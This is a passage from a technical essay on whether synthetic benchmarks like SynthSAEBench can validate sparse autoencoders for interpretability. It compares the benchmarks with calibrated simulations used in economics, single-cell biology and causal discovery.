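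*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes this condition and allows for noise. The data no longer have to include every set of features, but the sets that contain a given feature must have no other feature in common. A child that always fires with its parent fails this condition, because every set that contains the child also contains the parent. In SynthSAEBench, 10,752 of the 16,384 features are children of this kind. They make the dictionary non-unique, since $\mathbf c-\alpha\mathbf p$ can always replace $\mathbf c$. Failing the condition wouldn't be enough to establish this, because Garfinkle and Hillar prove only that their conditions are sufficient.

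Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench by extending the kind of model that Gribonval and Schnass analysed. They made the samples more realistic by adding superposition, correlations and hierarchy, each of which breaks a condition of at least one of these theorems. Making a generator more realistic can therefore make its dictionary less certain.

The theorems also describe ideal solutions, which trained SAEs may not reach. In the long-tailed test by Korznikov and colleagues, every SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%. None of them reproduced the data exactly, so a guarantee for exact solutions does not apply.

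A uniqueness theorem would not settle which features the model uses, even if all its conditions held. Suppose the experimenter plants the merged dictionary from the earlier example. At most one of its features is active on any token, and each is active on some tokens. This meets the conditions of Hillar and Sommer for $k=1$, so the merged dictionary is the only dictionary of two features that explains the data with at most one active at a time. But the separate dictionary explains the same data with up to two features active at a time, and the model might use that one.

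Applying a uniqueness theorem to a real model requires assuming that the model's own features are at least as sparse as the planted ones and no more numerous. Interference gives some reason to expect sparse features, because a network in superposition makes fewer errors when fewer features are active at once. But a less sparse dictionary can make later computation easier. For example, a layer that detects whether a text mentions any animal can use one feature from the separate dictionary, but has to combine two from the merged one. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about how the network computes, and matching its activations cannot confirm it.

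### Evidence from the rest of the network

Another reply is that the rest of the network can provide evidence for choosing between explanations that fit the activations equally well. Later layers turn activations into predictions, so their weights and their responses to edited activations might show which features they use.

For an activation $\mathbf a$, the separate dictionary gives the parent the coefficient $\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf a$, while the merged dictionary gives its first feature the coefficient $(\mathbf p-\mathbf c)\cdot\mathbf a$. Input weights along $\mathbf p$ in many next-layer neurons would suggest that the network reads the parent on all 20% of tokens, while weights along $\mathbf p-\mathbf c$ would suggest that it reads the feature that excludes the child. A network could also contain both kinds of neuron, in which case it would use both dictionaries.

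A seemingly more direct test, removing a feature from an activation and observing the effect, would support both dictionaries in this example. On a token where both the parent and the child fire, removing the child leaves $\mathbf p$, the normal activation of a token with only the parent. Removing the merged feature leaves zero, the normal activation of a token with neither. Both edits produce activations that occur regularly in the network, so each should have the effect that its dictionary predicts.

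Removing the parent from that token would be more informative because only $\mathbf c$ would remain, but the merged dictionary has no feature whose removal does this. $\mathbf c$ never occurs naturally on its own, and training did not shape the network's response to that case. The experimenter therefore has no natural behaviour to compare the result with.

Such edits can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which the edited direction had two parts. One part correlated with a concept but had no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit transferred the signal from the first part to the second, changing the answer through a pathway the model did not otherwise use. The opposite error is also possible, since removing a feature the model uses may change nothing if another pathway has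 the same effect.

Careful experiments can exclude some of these problems. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation:

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+D(\mathbf z'-\mathbf z),$$

where $\mathbf z$ and $\mathbf z'$ are the latents' values before and after the edit. This avoids the added reconstruction error, but the edited activation may still be one that never occurs naturally. They conclude that a controlled edit supports a causal claim about the edit itself, and that explaining how the unedited model works requires further evidence.

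Korznikov and colleagues' causal test is too weak to identify a dictionary. It checks whether editing latents can change one attribute of the model's output without changing others. SAEs with partly random components scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. If random directions can pass this test, passing it doesn't show that a dictionary contains the model's own features.

The error-correction test of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim may be more useful, since it picked out the true directions in a toy model. The merged direction is 45 degrees from both the parent and the child, so the test might indicate which dictionary the later layers use. But they did not try it on features that always fire together.

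If causal tests did identify the right dictionary, the experimenter would know which features to plant. Calibration could not supply this information, because a generator that only samples activations has no later layers in which to test an edit. A benchmark would have to plant both the features and the computation that uses them. InterpBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, provides partly synthetic transformers, but it was designed to test methods that search for circuits (the groups of components that carry out a task), not to evaluate SAEs.

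### Assumptions removed, kept and added

Each kind of match replaces some of the experimenter's guesses with measurements but depends on new choices. A spectrum, for example, is compatible with many dictionaries because different sets of features can produce the same covariance. Co-occurrence counts describe the features more directly, but they are circular when they come from an SAE. The last row of the table covers the hypothetical case in which a generator with planted features reproduces the entire distribution of single-token activations.

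| What the generator matches | Assumptions removed | Assumptions kept | Assumptions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | The average length of activations and its spread | How many features are active, how strong they are and whether they fire together | The sampled tokens, including any outliers, represent those on which the SAE will train |
| Mean and spectrum | The offset from the origin and the distribution of variance across directions | The number of features and their directions | The chosen rotation is suitable, or the chosen frequencies, strengths and co-firing are the true source of the spectrum |
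| Firing rates and co-occurrence | Invented rates, independent firings or an invented hierarchy | Features missing from the counts do not matter, and features that fire together have the right angles between them | The latents, words or labels used for counting correspond to the model's features |
| Full distribution | SAEs behave on the samples as they do on real activations | The planted dictionary is the one the model uses | The tests were powerful enough to detect any remaining difference; if a uniqueness theorem supports the dictionary, the model's own features are at least as sparse and no more numerous |

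## Using a recovery score to reject, rank or rate a method

An experimenter who doesn't know a language model's true dictionary can still draw some conclusions from a recovery score. They might use it to reject a method, rank several methods, or rate one method by the share of real features it finds. Rejecting a method only requires that the synthetic activations be no harder than real ones. A ranking carries over to real activations if the remaining differences between the two don't change the order of the methods. A rating is much stricter because it requires the score itself to be the same on both.

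### Rejecting a method that fails

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails even when the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar argument about their own generator, whose features fire independently. Three of their four SAE designs fail even in this simplified setting, so they expect a more realistic setting to be harder.

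Both arguments fail if the generator is harder than real activations in some other respect, as the sanity-check generator probably is. It places 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, which gives a mean maximum cosine of about 0.37, compared with 0.15 for SynthSAEBench. Reaching 0.37 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b would take more than $10^{70}$ random directions. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is 0.45 of a coefficient, about twice the level in SynthSAEBench. Nobody has measured how many features are active per token in Gemma-2-2b, but matching that interference would take about 460, far more than the 20 to 60 that current generators use.

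Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs commonly have 32 to 256 latents per dimension. That range describes the SAEs researchers train, not how many features a model has. The small space also adds difficulty, since the same ratio in 2,304 dimensions would give an overlap of only 0.09.

Experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions matters a great deal. Their easiest setting resembles the sanity check, with almost as many features (3,072), equal rates and independent firings, but it has 768 dimensions instead of 100. In that setting, ReLU SAEs recovered the directions as well as TopK did. The other designs generally recovered them well too, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which recovered almost nothing in 100 dimensions. A more realistic number of dimensions therefore seems to have made the task easier. However, TopK also failed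 in 768 dimensions with 16 features per dimension, where the overlap is only about 0.15. The designs that failed the sanity check may therefore fail on real activations too, but the sanity check alone is not enough to show that they do.

To blame a method for failing, an experimenter also needs evidence that the task is solvable. Korznikov and colleagues have that evidence for equal firing rates, where TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and BatchTopK only 3 of 3,200. The samples evidently contain enough information, so the problem is in the failing SAEs or their training. With unequal rates, no design recovered more than 43%, and without a more successful method we can't tell how much more was possible. Choi and colleagues do have a more successful method, their sparse-coding algorithm ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each sample. It recovered nearly all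 features in all 16 of their settings.

The sanity check is better evidence against the general rule that good reconstruction implies good recovery. The three designs that failed with equal rates still explained about 67% of the variance, and one counterexample is enough to refute the rule. But good reconstruction is easy in 100 dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions, the best match for any given activation has a cosine of about 0.35, so it accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length. Choosing 20 directions greedily, each to fit what the previous ones left over, would account for more than 80%. Choosing 25 directions out of 4,096 in 768 dimensions would account for only about a third. High explained variance is therefore harder to reach with the wrong features in a realistically large space, though still possible.

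### Why one study reports 8% and another 0.88

With unequal firing rates, the three weaker designs in the sanity check recovered 7 to 9% of the features and explained 71% of the variance. On SynthSAEBench, the best SAE had an F1 of 0.88. The studies use different generators and score different things, so these results do not necessarily contradict each other.

| | Sanity check | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
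| Planted features and latents | 3,200 and 3,200 | 16,384 and 4,096 |
| Mean maximum cosine between features | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Score | Share of all features with a latent close enough | F1, averaged over latents |
| Effect of a feature that no latent finds | Lowers the score | None |
| Share of features that a flawless SAE would recover | 100% | 25% |

The sanity check weights every feature equally, however rarely it fires. Korznikov and colleagues report that their SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. If an SAE recovered exactly the most common 8% of features, those would account for about 55% of all firings. The most common 43%, the share TopK recovered, would account for about 99%. Weighted by firings, these results look much less like failure, and an explained variance of 71% is less surprising. SynthSAEBench has the opposite bias because its F1 ignores missed features.

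The sanity check's result also depends on its matching threshold, a cosine of 0.8, which Korznikov and colleagues state only for equal rates but presumably used for unequal ones too. The merged latent in the earlier parent-child example would fall below this threshold, even though its F1 for the child is 1. MCC is an average cosine, so a score of 0.79 could mean that every latent narrowly misses the threshold, or that three quarters of the latents are perfect and the rest are no better than random. The published figures don't show exactly how much of the gap comes from the generator, the score or the threshold, but the score alone could account for much of it.

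Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised classifiers on two million of the same activations, with the true firings as labels. These classifiers had a mean F1 of 0.974, which makes even 0.88 look low. The activations therefore contain more information about the features than the latents extract, although part of the difference comes from the scoring. They tuned each classifier's threshold on separate samples to maximise its F1, whereas a latent counts as firing whenever its value is above zero. They also scored the classifiers on the 4,096 most common features, while the SAE's average covers whichever features its latents match.

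Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the encoder. Choi and colleagues kept the directions of a trained TopK SAE fixed and optimised the coefficients separately for each sample. In the easiest setting, the correlation between learned and planted coefficients rose from 0.86 to 0.95. An SAE can therefore have nearly the right directions and still activate features on the wrong samples.

### Ranking SAE designs

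Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on SynthSAEBench: L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. They varied L0 from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value. Two of the designs control sparsity indirectly, through a penalty, so a program adjusted the penalty during training to reach the intended L0. Scores varied very little between seeds.

Benchmarks on language models are rarely as precise as synthetic ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2b, with three seeds each. Only seven of the 34 scores differed reliably between variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. A synthetic benchmark can detect much smaller improvements, provided that it ranks methods correctly.

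As evidence that it is, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five results that researchers already knew from language models and that SynthSAEBench reproduces.

| Result | How far it supports the generator |
|---|---|
| Supervised classifiers detect features better than latents | Little, because the classifiers have labels on any data |
| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | Little, because more firings tend to have this effect on any data |
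| BatchTopK and JumpReLU score about the same | Somewhat, although the experimenters tuned JumpReLU for the synthetic data |
| Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction | More, because most designs do not combine the two |
| Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but have poor latents | More, for the same reason |

The last two results are the most informative, but they do little to confirm the generator's settings. The contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit held in most of the parameter sweeps, so a generator with quite different settings would have reproduced it too. The experimenters also knew all five results beforehand. Correctly predicting the ranking of a new design before anyone had tested it on a language model would be better evidence.

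SynthSAEBench may also favour the Matryoshka SAE by accident. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made its nested groups 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents wide, and the first three widths equal the numbers of roots, children and grandchildren in the generator. The smallest group therefore has exactly one latent for each root, and the roots are the most common features. The sweep with deeper trees kept the 128 roots, so it would not have revealed this advantage, but changing the group sizes would be an easy way to test for it.

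A second team, Korznikov and colleagues, obtained a different ranking on the same generator, SynthSAEBench. They ran their four designs on it and measured how close the learned directions came to the planted ones, using the mean maximum cosine between the two dictionaries.

| Design | Cosine at L0 20 | Cosine at L0 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
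| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The Matryoshka SAE came last here, although it beat JumpReLU and BatchTopK in the benchmark's own runs. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not report plain TopK.) The generator was the same, so the reversal must come from the training setup or the score. One likely difference is the number of latents. If the cosine is an average over all 16,384 features, 4,096 latents could not reach 0.83, because one latent can't be that close to four nearly orthogonal features. Another likely difference is the extra loss term that revives dead latents, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso redesigned for the Matryoshka SAE. They found that the redesign helped, especially at low L0. A ranking therefore depends on the training recipe and the score as well as the generator, and better calibration would not remove that dependence.

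Tests on real activations partly support the benchmark's ranking. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on two language models and two vision models and measured how well the single most informative latent identified a known class. One of the language models was Pythia-160m, the source of SynthSAEBench's norm statistics.

| Design | Pythia-160m | GPT-2 small | CLIP (vision) | DINOv2 (vision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
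| ReLU | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The language and vision columns use different measures of accuracy, so scores can be compared only within a column. Matching Pursuit did worst on both language models, as SynthSAEBench would predict, but Matryoshka had no lead. On the vision models, Matching Pursuit did better than Matryoshka. This test measures detection of labelled classes, not feature recovery, but it is similar to the tests on which SynthSAEBench claims its results agree with those from language models. I would trust SynthSAEBench's evidence against Matching Pursuit on language models more than its evidence for Matryoshka.

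Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's success on their own synthetic data an artifact of the simplified setup. On Gemma-2-2b, they compared trained SAEs with three baselines: one with random decoder directions, one whose directions had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting values, and one with a random encoder. The TopK baselines came close to the trained TopK SAE, just as the baselines for other designs did. But if these tests barely distinguish learned directions from random ones, they could also miss a real advantage of TopK. (They aren't completely blind. For BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and causal editing.)

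### Judging the tests used on real models

Chanin turned the comparison around in May 2026 and used SynthSAEBench to check the tests that researchers apply to SAEs on language models. He trained 35 SAEs on it, covering the same five designs at seven values of L0. He then wrote synthetic versions of three tests from SAEBench and checked whether SAEs with higher recovery scores also did better on them:

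- Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a feature from a few latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most important for one class and measures whether detection of that class suffers more than detection of related classes.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are switched off.

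The table gives rank correlations across the 35 SAEs. A good test should correlate positively with at least one of the recovery scores.

| Test | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
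| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin concludes that sparse probing is reasonably reliable and that researchers should avoid TPP and SCR. But almost every SAE scored above 0.99 when probed for single features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also doesn't use the learned directions, so shuffling which direction belongs to which latent in a real SAE left its probing score unchanged at 0.86. The shuffle would not change the MCC either, because the MCC compares the learned directions with the true ones without regard to when the latents fire. A badly broken SAE can therefore score well on both metrics.

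These verdicts could depend on the generator. Chanin repeated the analysis on three altered versions of SynthSAEBench, training five new SAEs on each.

| Generator | Sparse probing, 16 latents | SCR, 10 latents | TPP, 10 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.49 | +0.65 | +0.18 |
| More variable strengths | +0.90 | +0.90 | +0.75 |
| Firing rates halved | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.65 |
| Firing rates raised by half | +1.00 | −0.10 | +0.77 |

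(All figures are rank correlations with the MCC. The TPP column also includes three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one, which tends to raise the correlation, especially among so few SAEs.)

Chanin treats the change in SCR's correlation from +0.90 to −0.10 as further evidence against SCR and argues that noise in the choice of tasks cannot explain it. The choice of SAEs is a larger source of noise. With only five SAEs, a true correlation of 0.65 could plausibly be measured as anything from about −0.5 to almost 1. He attributes sparse probing's correlation of zero to the way the MCC varied with L0 on that generator and does not count it as a failure. The same explanation might apply to SCR's −0.10. TPP looks useless on the original generator and fairly good on the other three, though the added SAEs make this comparison uncertain. The table does not show that any of these conclusions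 holds across generators.

The advice to avoid SCR and TPP would stand even if SynthSAEBench were unrealistic, because two of the findings against them don't involve a generator. On Gemma-2-2b, both scores fell during training when the test switched off 500 latents. Repeated TPP measurements with ten latents on one real SAE had a standard deviation equal to 39% of their mean. In SynthSAEBench, the perfect SAE, which has the 4,096 most common planted directions and the true coefficients, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. A possible reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one latent for a single feature, so switching off ten also removes nine that represent something else. The same could happen in a language model whenever one latent captures a concept cleanly.

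The audit is also somewhat circular. SynthSAEBench cites its agreement with SAEBench results as part of its defense, and the audit then uses SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench. An error shared by both could go unnoticed, so evidence from outside the pair, such as scores that fall during training, is more useful than another correlation between them.

### Why there is no percentage for real models

An F1 of 0.88 on SynthSAEBench does not mean that an SAE finds 88% of a language model's features, or even of the planted ones. Shi and colleagues note that a claim about a recovered feature needs a reference for the claimed property. A claim about the share of features found would need a reference that includes the total number of features. If all 4,096 latents were perfect, they would cover 25% of 16,384 features but only 0.0004% of a billion.

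An experimenter could avoid needing the total by measuring what share of the latents match a real feature. But this still requires knowing the true dictionary, and matching the activations does not reveal it.

Agreement between training runs is not a reliable way around these two problems because, as Choi and colleagues say, consistency does not establish recovery. In their synthetic experiments, recovery correlated at 0.90 with agreement between the directions learned in different runs, and at 0.99 with agreement between coefficients. Agreement is also easy to measure on real activations, where matched directions from different runs had an average cosine of 0.84 for ConSDL and about 0.71 for the SAEs across four models. However, estimating recovery from these values would require the synthetic relationship to hold for real activations, and all 16 synthetic settings had independent firings,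 with no feature implying another. In the earlier parent-child example, every run might learn the merged dictionary, giving perfect agreement at an MCC of 0.85.

Disagreement between runs can at least put an upper limit on recovery. If two latents each have a cosine of $c$ with the same feature, the cosine between them is at least $2c^2-1$. An average agreement of 0.71 therefore caps the average recovery at about 0.93. This assumes that matched latents represent the same feature. An SAE with too few latents could learn different correct features in each run, and the cap would then be too low.

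For now, a rating has to be reported with its assumptions, especially the number of features, which calibrating the norms and the spectrum does not determine.

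## Calibrated simulations checked against real data in other sciences

Nobody knows a real model's dictionary, so nobody can check directly whether SAEs rank in the same order on real activations as on synthetic ones. Researchers in some other sciences can run this kind of check. They also test methods on simulated data with planted answers, but they know the answers for a few real datasets independently, from an experiment or expert labels. Their results show that whether a simulation ranks methods correctly does not depend only on how well it matches the statistics of real data.

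### Choosing an estimator in economics

Economists often estimate the effect of a job-training programme by comparing participants with similar people who did not take part. Many estimators can make this comparison, and their answers differ. Two groups of economists proposed testing the estimators on simulations that resemble the dataset at hand. In the *placebo* design of Huber and colleagues, the experimenter labels some non-participants as participants, using the characteristics that predict participation in the real data, so the true effect is zero. In the *structured* design of Busso and colleagues, the experimenter draws artificial people from distributions fitted to the real data and can calculate the true effect. The planted effect has the same role as the planted dictionary in an SAE benchmark.

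Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, worked out when such a simulation will pick the better of two estimators. The mean squared error (MSE) of estimator $j$ on a sample of $n$ people is

$$\text{MSE}_j=b_j^2+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{n},$$

where $b_j$ is its bias, the error that remains on average over many samples, and $\sigma_j^2/n$ is its variance from sample to sample. They conclude that the simulation is guaranteed to pick the better estimator only if it reproduces both biases and the order of the variances. If the biases differ, even this is not quite enough. Suppose the biases are 0 and 1 and the variances 2 and 0.5, so that the second estimator has the lower MSE (1.5 against 2). A simulation with the right biases but variances of 0.8 and 0.5 would favour the first.

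The simulated effect can differ from the real one, although an earlier version of the paper, *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani and Sloczynski, 2013), concluded that the two must be equal. For SAEs, that stricter condition would require planting the real dictionary, which would defeat the purpose of the benchmark. The later condition allows the planted dictionary to be wrong as long as each SAE design makes errors of the same size on planted and real features.

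Advani and colleagues showed how easily the condition can fail by applying both designs to 1,000 artificial datasets in which outcomes varied more among participants than among non-participants. This difference in variance made a weighting estimator better than linear regression. Because neither design reproduced the difference, the placebo design picked the better estimator for only 1.9% of the datasets and the structured design for 3.0%. When the two groups had equal variance, the designs picked the better estimator 97.6% and 100% of the time, respectively.

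Advani and colleagues then used real data from the National Supported Work programme, which randomly assigned disadvantaged workers to job experience in the 1970s. Comparing the two randomised groups puts the effect on earnings at 1,794 dollars. They replaced the experiment's control group with people from a national survey, drew 1,000 samples and applied seven estimators to each. Because they knew the experimental result, they could calculate each estimator's actual error and compare it with the simulations' prediction.

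The estimate of 1,794 dollars is uncertain, so they ran a second test in which the "participants" were people the experiment had randomly excluded from the programme, for whom the true effect is exactly zero. For a third test, they used the real data to build an artificial population in which recorded characteristics account for any systematic difference between participants and non-participants, as all the estimators assume.

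The table shows how much worse the chosen estimator was than the best one, as a percentage of the loss from choosing at random. Values above 100 mean the choice was worse than random.

| Test | Criterion | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect known from the experiment | Bias | 259 | 318 | 85 |
| Effect known from the experiment | MSE | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Effect exactly zero | Bias | 159 | 219 | 55 |
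| Effect exactly zero | MSE | 24 | 34 | 18 |
| Artificial population | Bias | 114 | 128 | 186 |
| Artificial population | MSE | 38 | 13 | 40 |

The bootstrap is a much simpler procedure. It repeatedly resamples the real data and measures how much each estimator's answer changes, without planting anything.

The fitted simulations did worse than random choice on bias in all three tests. In the first test, they chose estimators whose bias was on average about 500 to 600 dollars larger than the best one's, compared with about 190 dollars for random choice. They did much better than random choice on MSE, largely because they reproduced the estimators' variances well. The bootstrap did better still in the first two tests. But the structured simulation clearly beat the bootstrap on MSE in the artificial population, so a fitted simulation can sometimes add useful information.

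The closest equivalent of the bootstrap for SAEs is to retrain them on resampled real activations and measure how much their dictionaries change. This would miss systematic errors such as absorption, just as measuring agreement between training runs does. Those errors seem to be the larger problem for SAEs. If the analogy holds, SAE benchmarks need to reproduce the kind of error that the economic simulations predicted worst.

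Interpretability has no counterpart to the randomised experiment. Editing activations tests one proposed feature at a time and does not provide the complete list of features. Economists have a much easier check because they need only one number as their reference.

Advani and colleagues recommend applying several estimators to the real data and comparing the results. They also suggest varying properties such as sample size and unequal variance in simulations to see how each estimator responds. The parameter sweeps on SynthSAEBench have the same purpose.

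### Simulating single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells. Biologists use these counts to group cells into types, or to remove *batch effects*, which are differences between groups of samples that can come from how a laboratory processed them. In simulated data, researchers assign the type and batch labels themselves. Real datasets also have labels, from physically sorting the cells or from expert annotation, so researchers can run the same methods on real and simulated cells and compare the results.

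In *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues (2023) tested 16 simulators that estimate their parameters from real data. Using subsets of 12 published datasets, they compared real and simulated cells on gene-level statistics, such as each gene's average and variance; cell-level statistics, such as the total count per cell and the correlations between cells; and global statistics, which measured how strongly cell types or batches differed from one another.

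*A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Cao, Yang and Yang, 2021) had already compared 12 simulators with 35 real datasets on a range of properties. Crowell and colleagues note that this study did not examine how simulators affect comparisons between methods, so they also ran six batch-correction and nine clustering methods on both real and simulated cells. The table shows the simulators with the most informative results.

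| Simulator | Match to real statistics | Agreement with real batch-correction results | Agreement with real clustering rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZINB-WaVE | Among the best | Among the highest | Neither highest nor lowest |
| scDesign2 | Among the best | Cannot simulate batches | Among the highest |
| muscat | Among the best | Among the lowest | Among the lowest |
| SPsimSeq | Middling overall | Among the highest | Cannot simulate clusters |
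| SCRIP | Neither best nor worst | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
| POWSC | Among the worst on cells of a single group | Cannot simulate batches | Among the highest |

A close statistical match was neither necessary nor sufficient for a realistic ranking of methods. Muscat matched the statistics well but gave unreliable rankings for both clustering and batch correction, while POWSC matched them poorly but gave reliable rankings for clustering. Results also varied by task: SCRIP was realistic for batch correction but not for clustering. Closer matching still had some value, because ZINB-WaVE and scDesign2 did well on both the statistics and one of the method comparisons.

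Batch-correction scores were similar on real and simulated data, and the two sets of scores correlated well for most simulators. Clustering scores were consistently higher on simulated data, and the rankings of clustering methods correlated only weakly with those on real data. The clustering score was an F1 calculated after matching predicted and true clusters one to one, much like the matching used to compute the MCC. Crowell and colleagues attribute the inflated clustering scores to simulated cell types being less complex than real ones.

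Crowell and colleagues found that the gene-level statistics were largely redundant. For example, a gene's average count and the share of cells in which it appears had a correlation close to 1. The global statistics were the least redundant, and most simulators reproduced them poorly. The researchers argue that global structure should take priority when the simulated data will test clustering or batch correction, but they leave open which statistics matter for a given task.

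For activations, norms and individual firing rates are like the gene-level statistics, while co-occurrence and the angles between related features are closer to global structure. A generator that matches many statistics like norms and firing rates could therefore look well calibrated and still lack the properties that determine the ranking. SPsimSeq and scDesign2 both model correlations between genes with a Gaussian copula, which SynthSAEBench also uses for correlated firings. The copula may not be the reason for their good results, since POWSC did well on clustering without one.

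Most of the simulators could generate several types or batches only by adding differences the user specified. The few that estimated these differences from real data lost some of the ground truth, because the experimenter no longer decided which genes differed between types. The diffusion model of activations, which has no planted features, involves a similar trade-off.

Interpretability researchers could copy the design of this study by using labelled concepts, such as the language of a text, in place of cell types. They would build several generators that match real activations to different degrees, rank the same SAE designs on each, and compare these rankings with the designs' performance at detecting labelled concepts on a real model. SynthSAEBench's agreement with results from language models comes from one generator, so it cannot show whether closer calibration improves the ranking.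 The labels would cover only concepts that people thought to annotate, but expert labels for cells have a similar limitation.

### A pattern left by the simulator

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer which variables influence which others. Their output is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and a simulation plants such a graph. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that popular simulations gave away the direction of the arrows. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows never form a loop.)

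Suppose $A$ influences $B$, and $B$ influences $C$:

$$A=N_A,\qquad B=A+N_B,\qquad C=B+N_C,$$

where the three noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. The variances of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are then 1, 2 and 3, because each variable inherits the variance of its cause and adds its own. Sorting the variables by variance reveals the causal order.

If the noise is Gaussian, a chain from $C$ to $B$ to $A$ with weights of 0.67 and 0.5 and noise variances of 3, 0.67 and 0.5 could produce exactly the same data. Two causal graphs can therefore explain the same observations, just as two dictionaries can explain the same activations. A simulator that draws all weights and noise levels from the same ranges rarely produces the reversed chain with these values, so an algorithm can guess the direction from patterns specific to the simulator.

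An algorithm can exploit this pattern by minimising squared error. For $A$ and $B$ alone, the correct arrow leaves a total error of 2: the variance of $A$, which has no cause, plus the part of $B$'s variance that $A$ cannot predict. The reversed arrow leaves 2.5. Recording $A$ in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance to 100. The correct arrow then leaves an error of 101 and the reversed arrow only 52, so the algorithm chooses the reversed arrow even though the causal relation has not changed.

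Reisach and colleagues measure the pattern with *varsortability*, the share of causal paths that end in a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. A value of 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which used common settings. Their simple baseline sorts variables by variance, then predicts each one from those before it. On the simulated data, it matched two leading algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, the baseline did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS also did far worse than before.

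The real data used for comparison were measurements of proteins in cells, for which researchers have a reference graph. Varsortability was only 0.57 in these data, and the advantage seen in the simulations did not appear consistently. The simulations had used generic settings instead of values fitted to real data, so this failure is partly an argument for calibration. But computing varsortability requires knowing the causal graph, so on most real datasets an experimenter could measure every variance and still not know whether the variances follow the causal order.

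SynthSAEBench may contain a similar giveaway, because a feature's firing rate indicates its level in the hierarchy. In a language model, a general feature such as "reptile" could easily be rarer than a specific feature from another tree, such as "dog". The link between firing rate and level could help Matryoshka SAEs, on top of any advantage from their group sizes. An experimenter could test this by giving each tree its own overall frequency while keeping every child rarer than its parent. A simple baseline that exploits the generator's regularities, like the one based on sorting, would show how much of a score they account for.

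### Repairing and refitting the simulators

Rescaling every variable to variance 1 after the simulation removes the variance pattern but leaves a pattern in the correlations. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.71 between $A$ and $B$ and 0.82 between $B$ and $C$. Correlations tend to rise along the causal direction because each variable passes on more accumulated variance than the one before. Reisach and colleagues used this pattern to orient rescaled simulated chains correctly more often than chance.

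*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) identified a related pattern in $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that the other variables predict. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.50 for $A$, 0.75 for $B$ and 0.67 for $C$, so it increases along two of the three causal paths. Changing the variables' units does not affect $R^2$.

Later generators try to remove both patterns. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) rescales each variable during the simulation, before it influences the next one. In the chain, both correlations are then 0.71, and the data look the same in either direction. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) proposes another generator, in which $R^2$ reveals less of the causal order than it does in two common simulators. These repairs remove known shortcuts but don't otherwise make the data more realistic. *The Landscape of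 Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a survey, argues that synthetic data remain much simpler than real data even after such repairs and so overstate performance. It also rejects the view that too few real datasets are suitable for testing.

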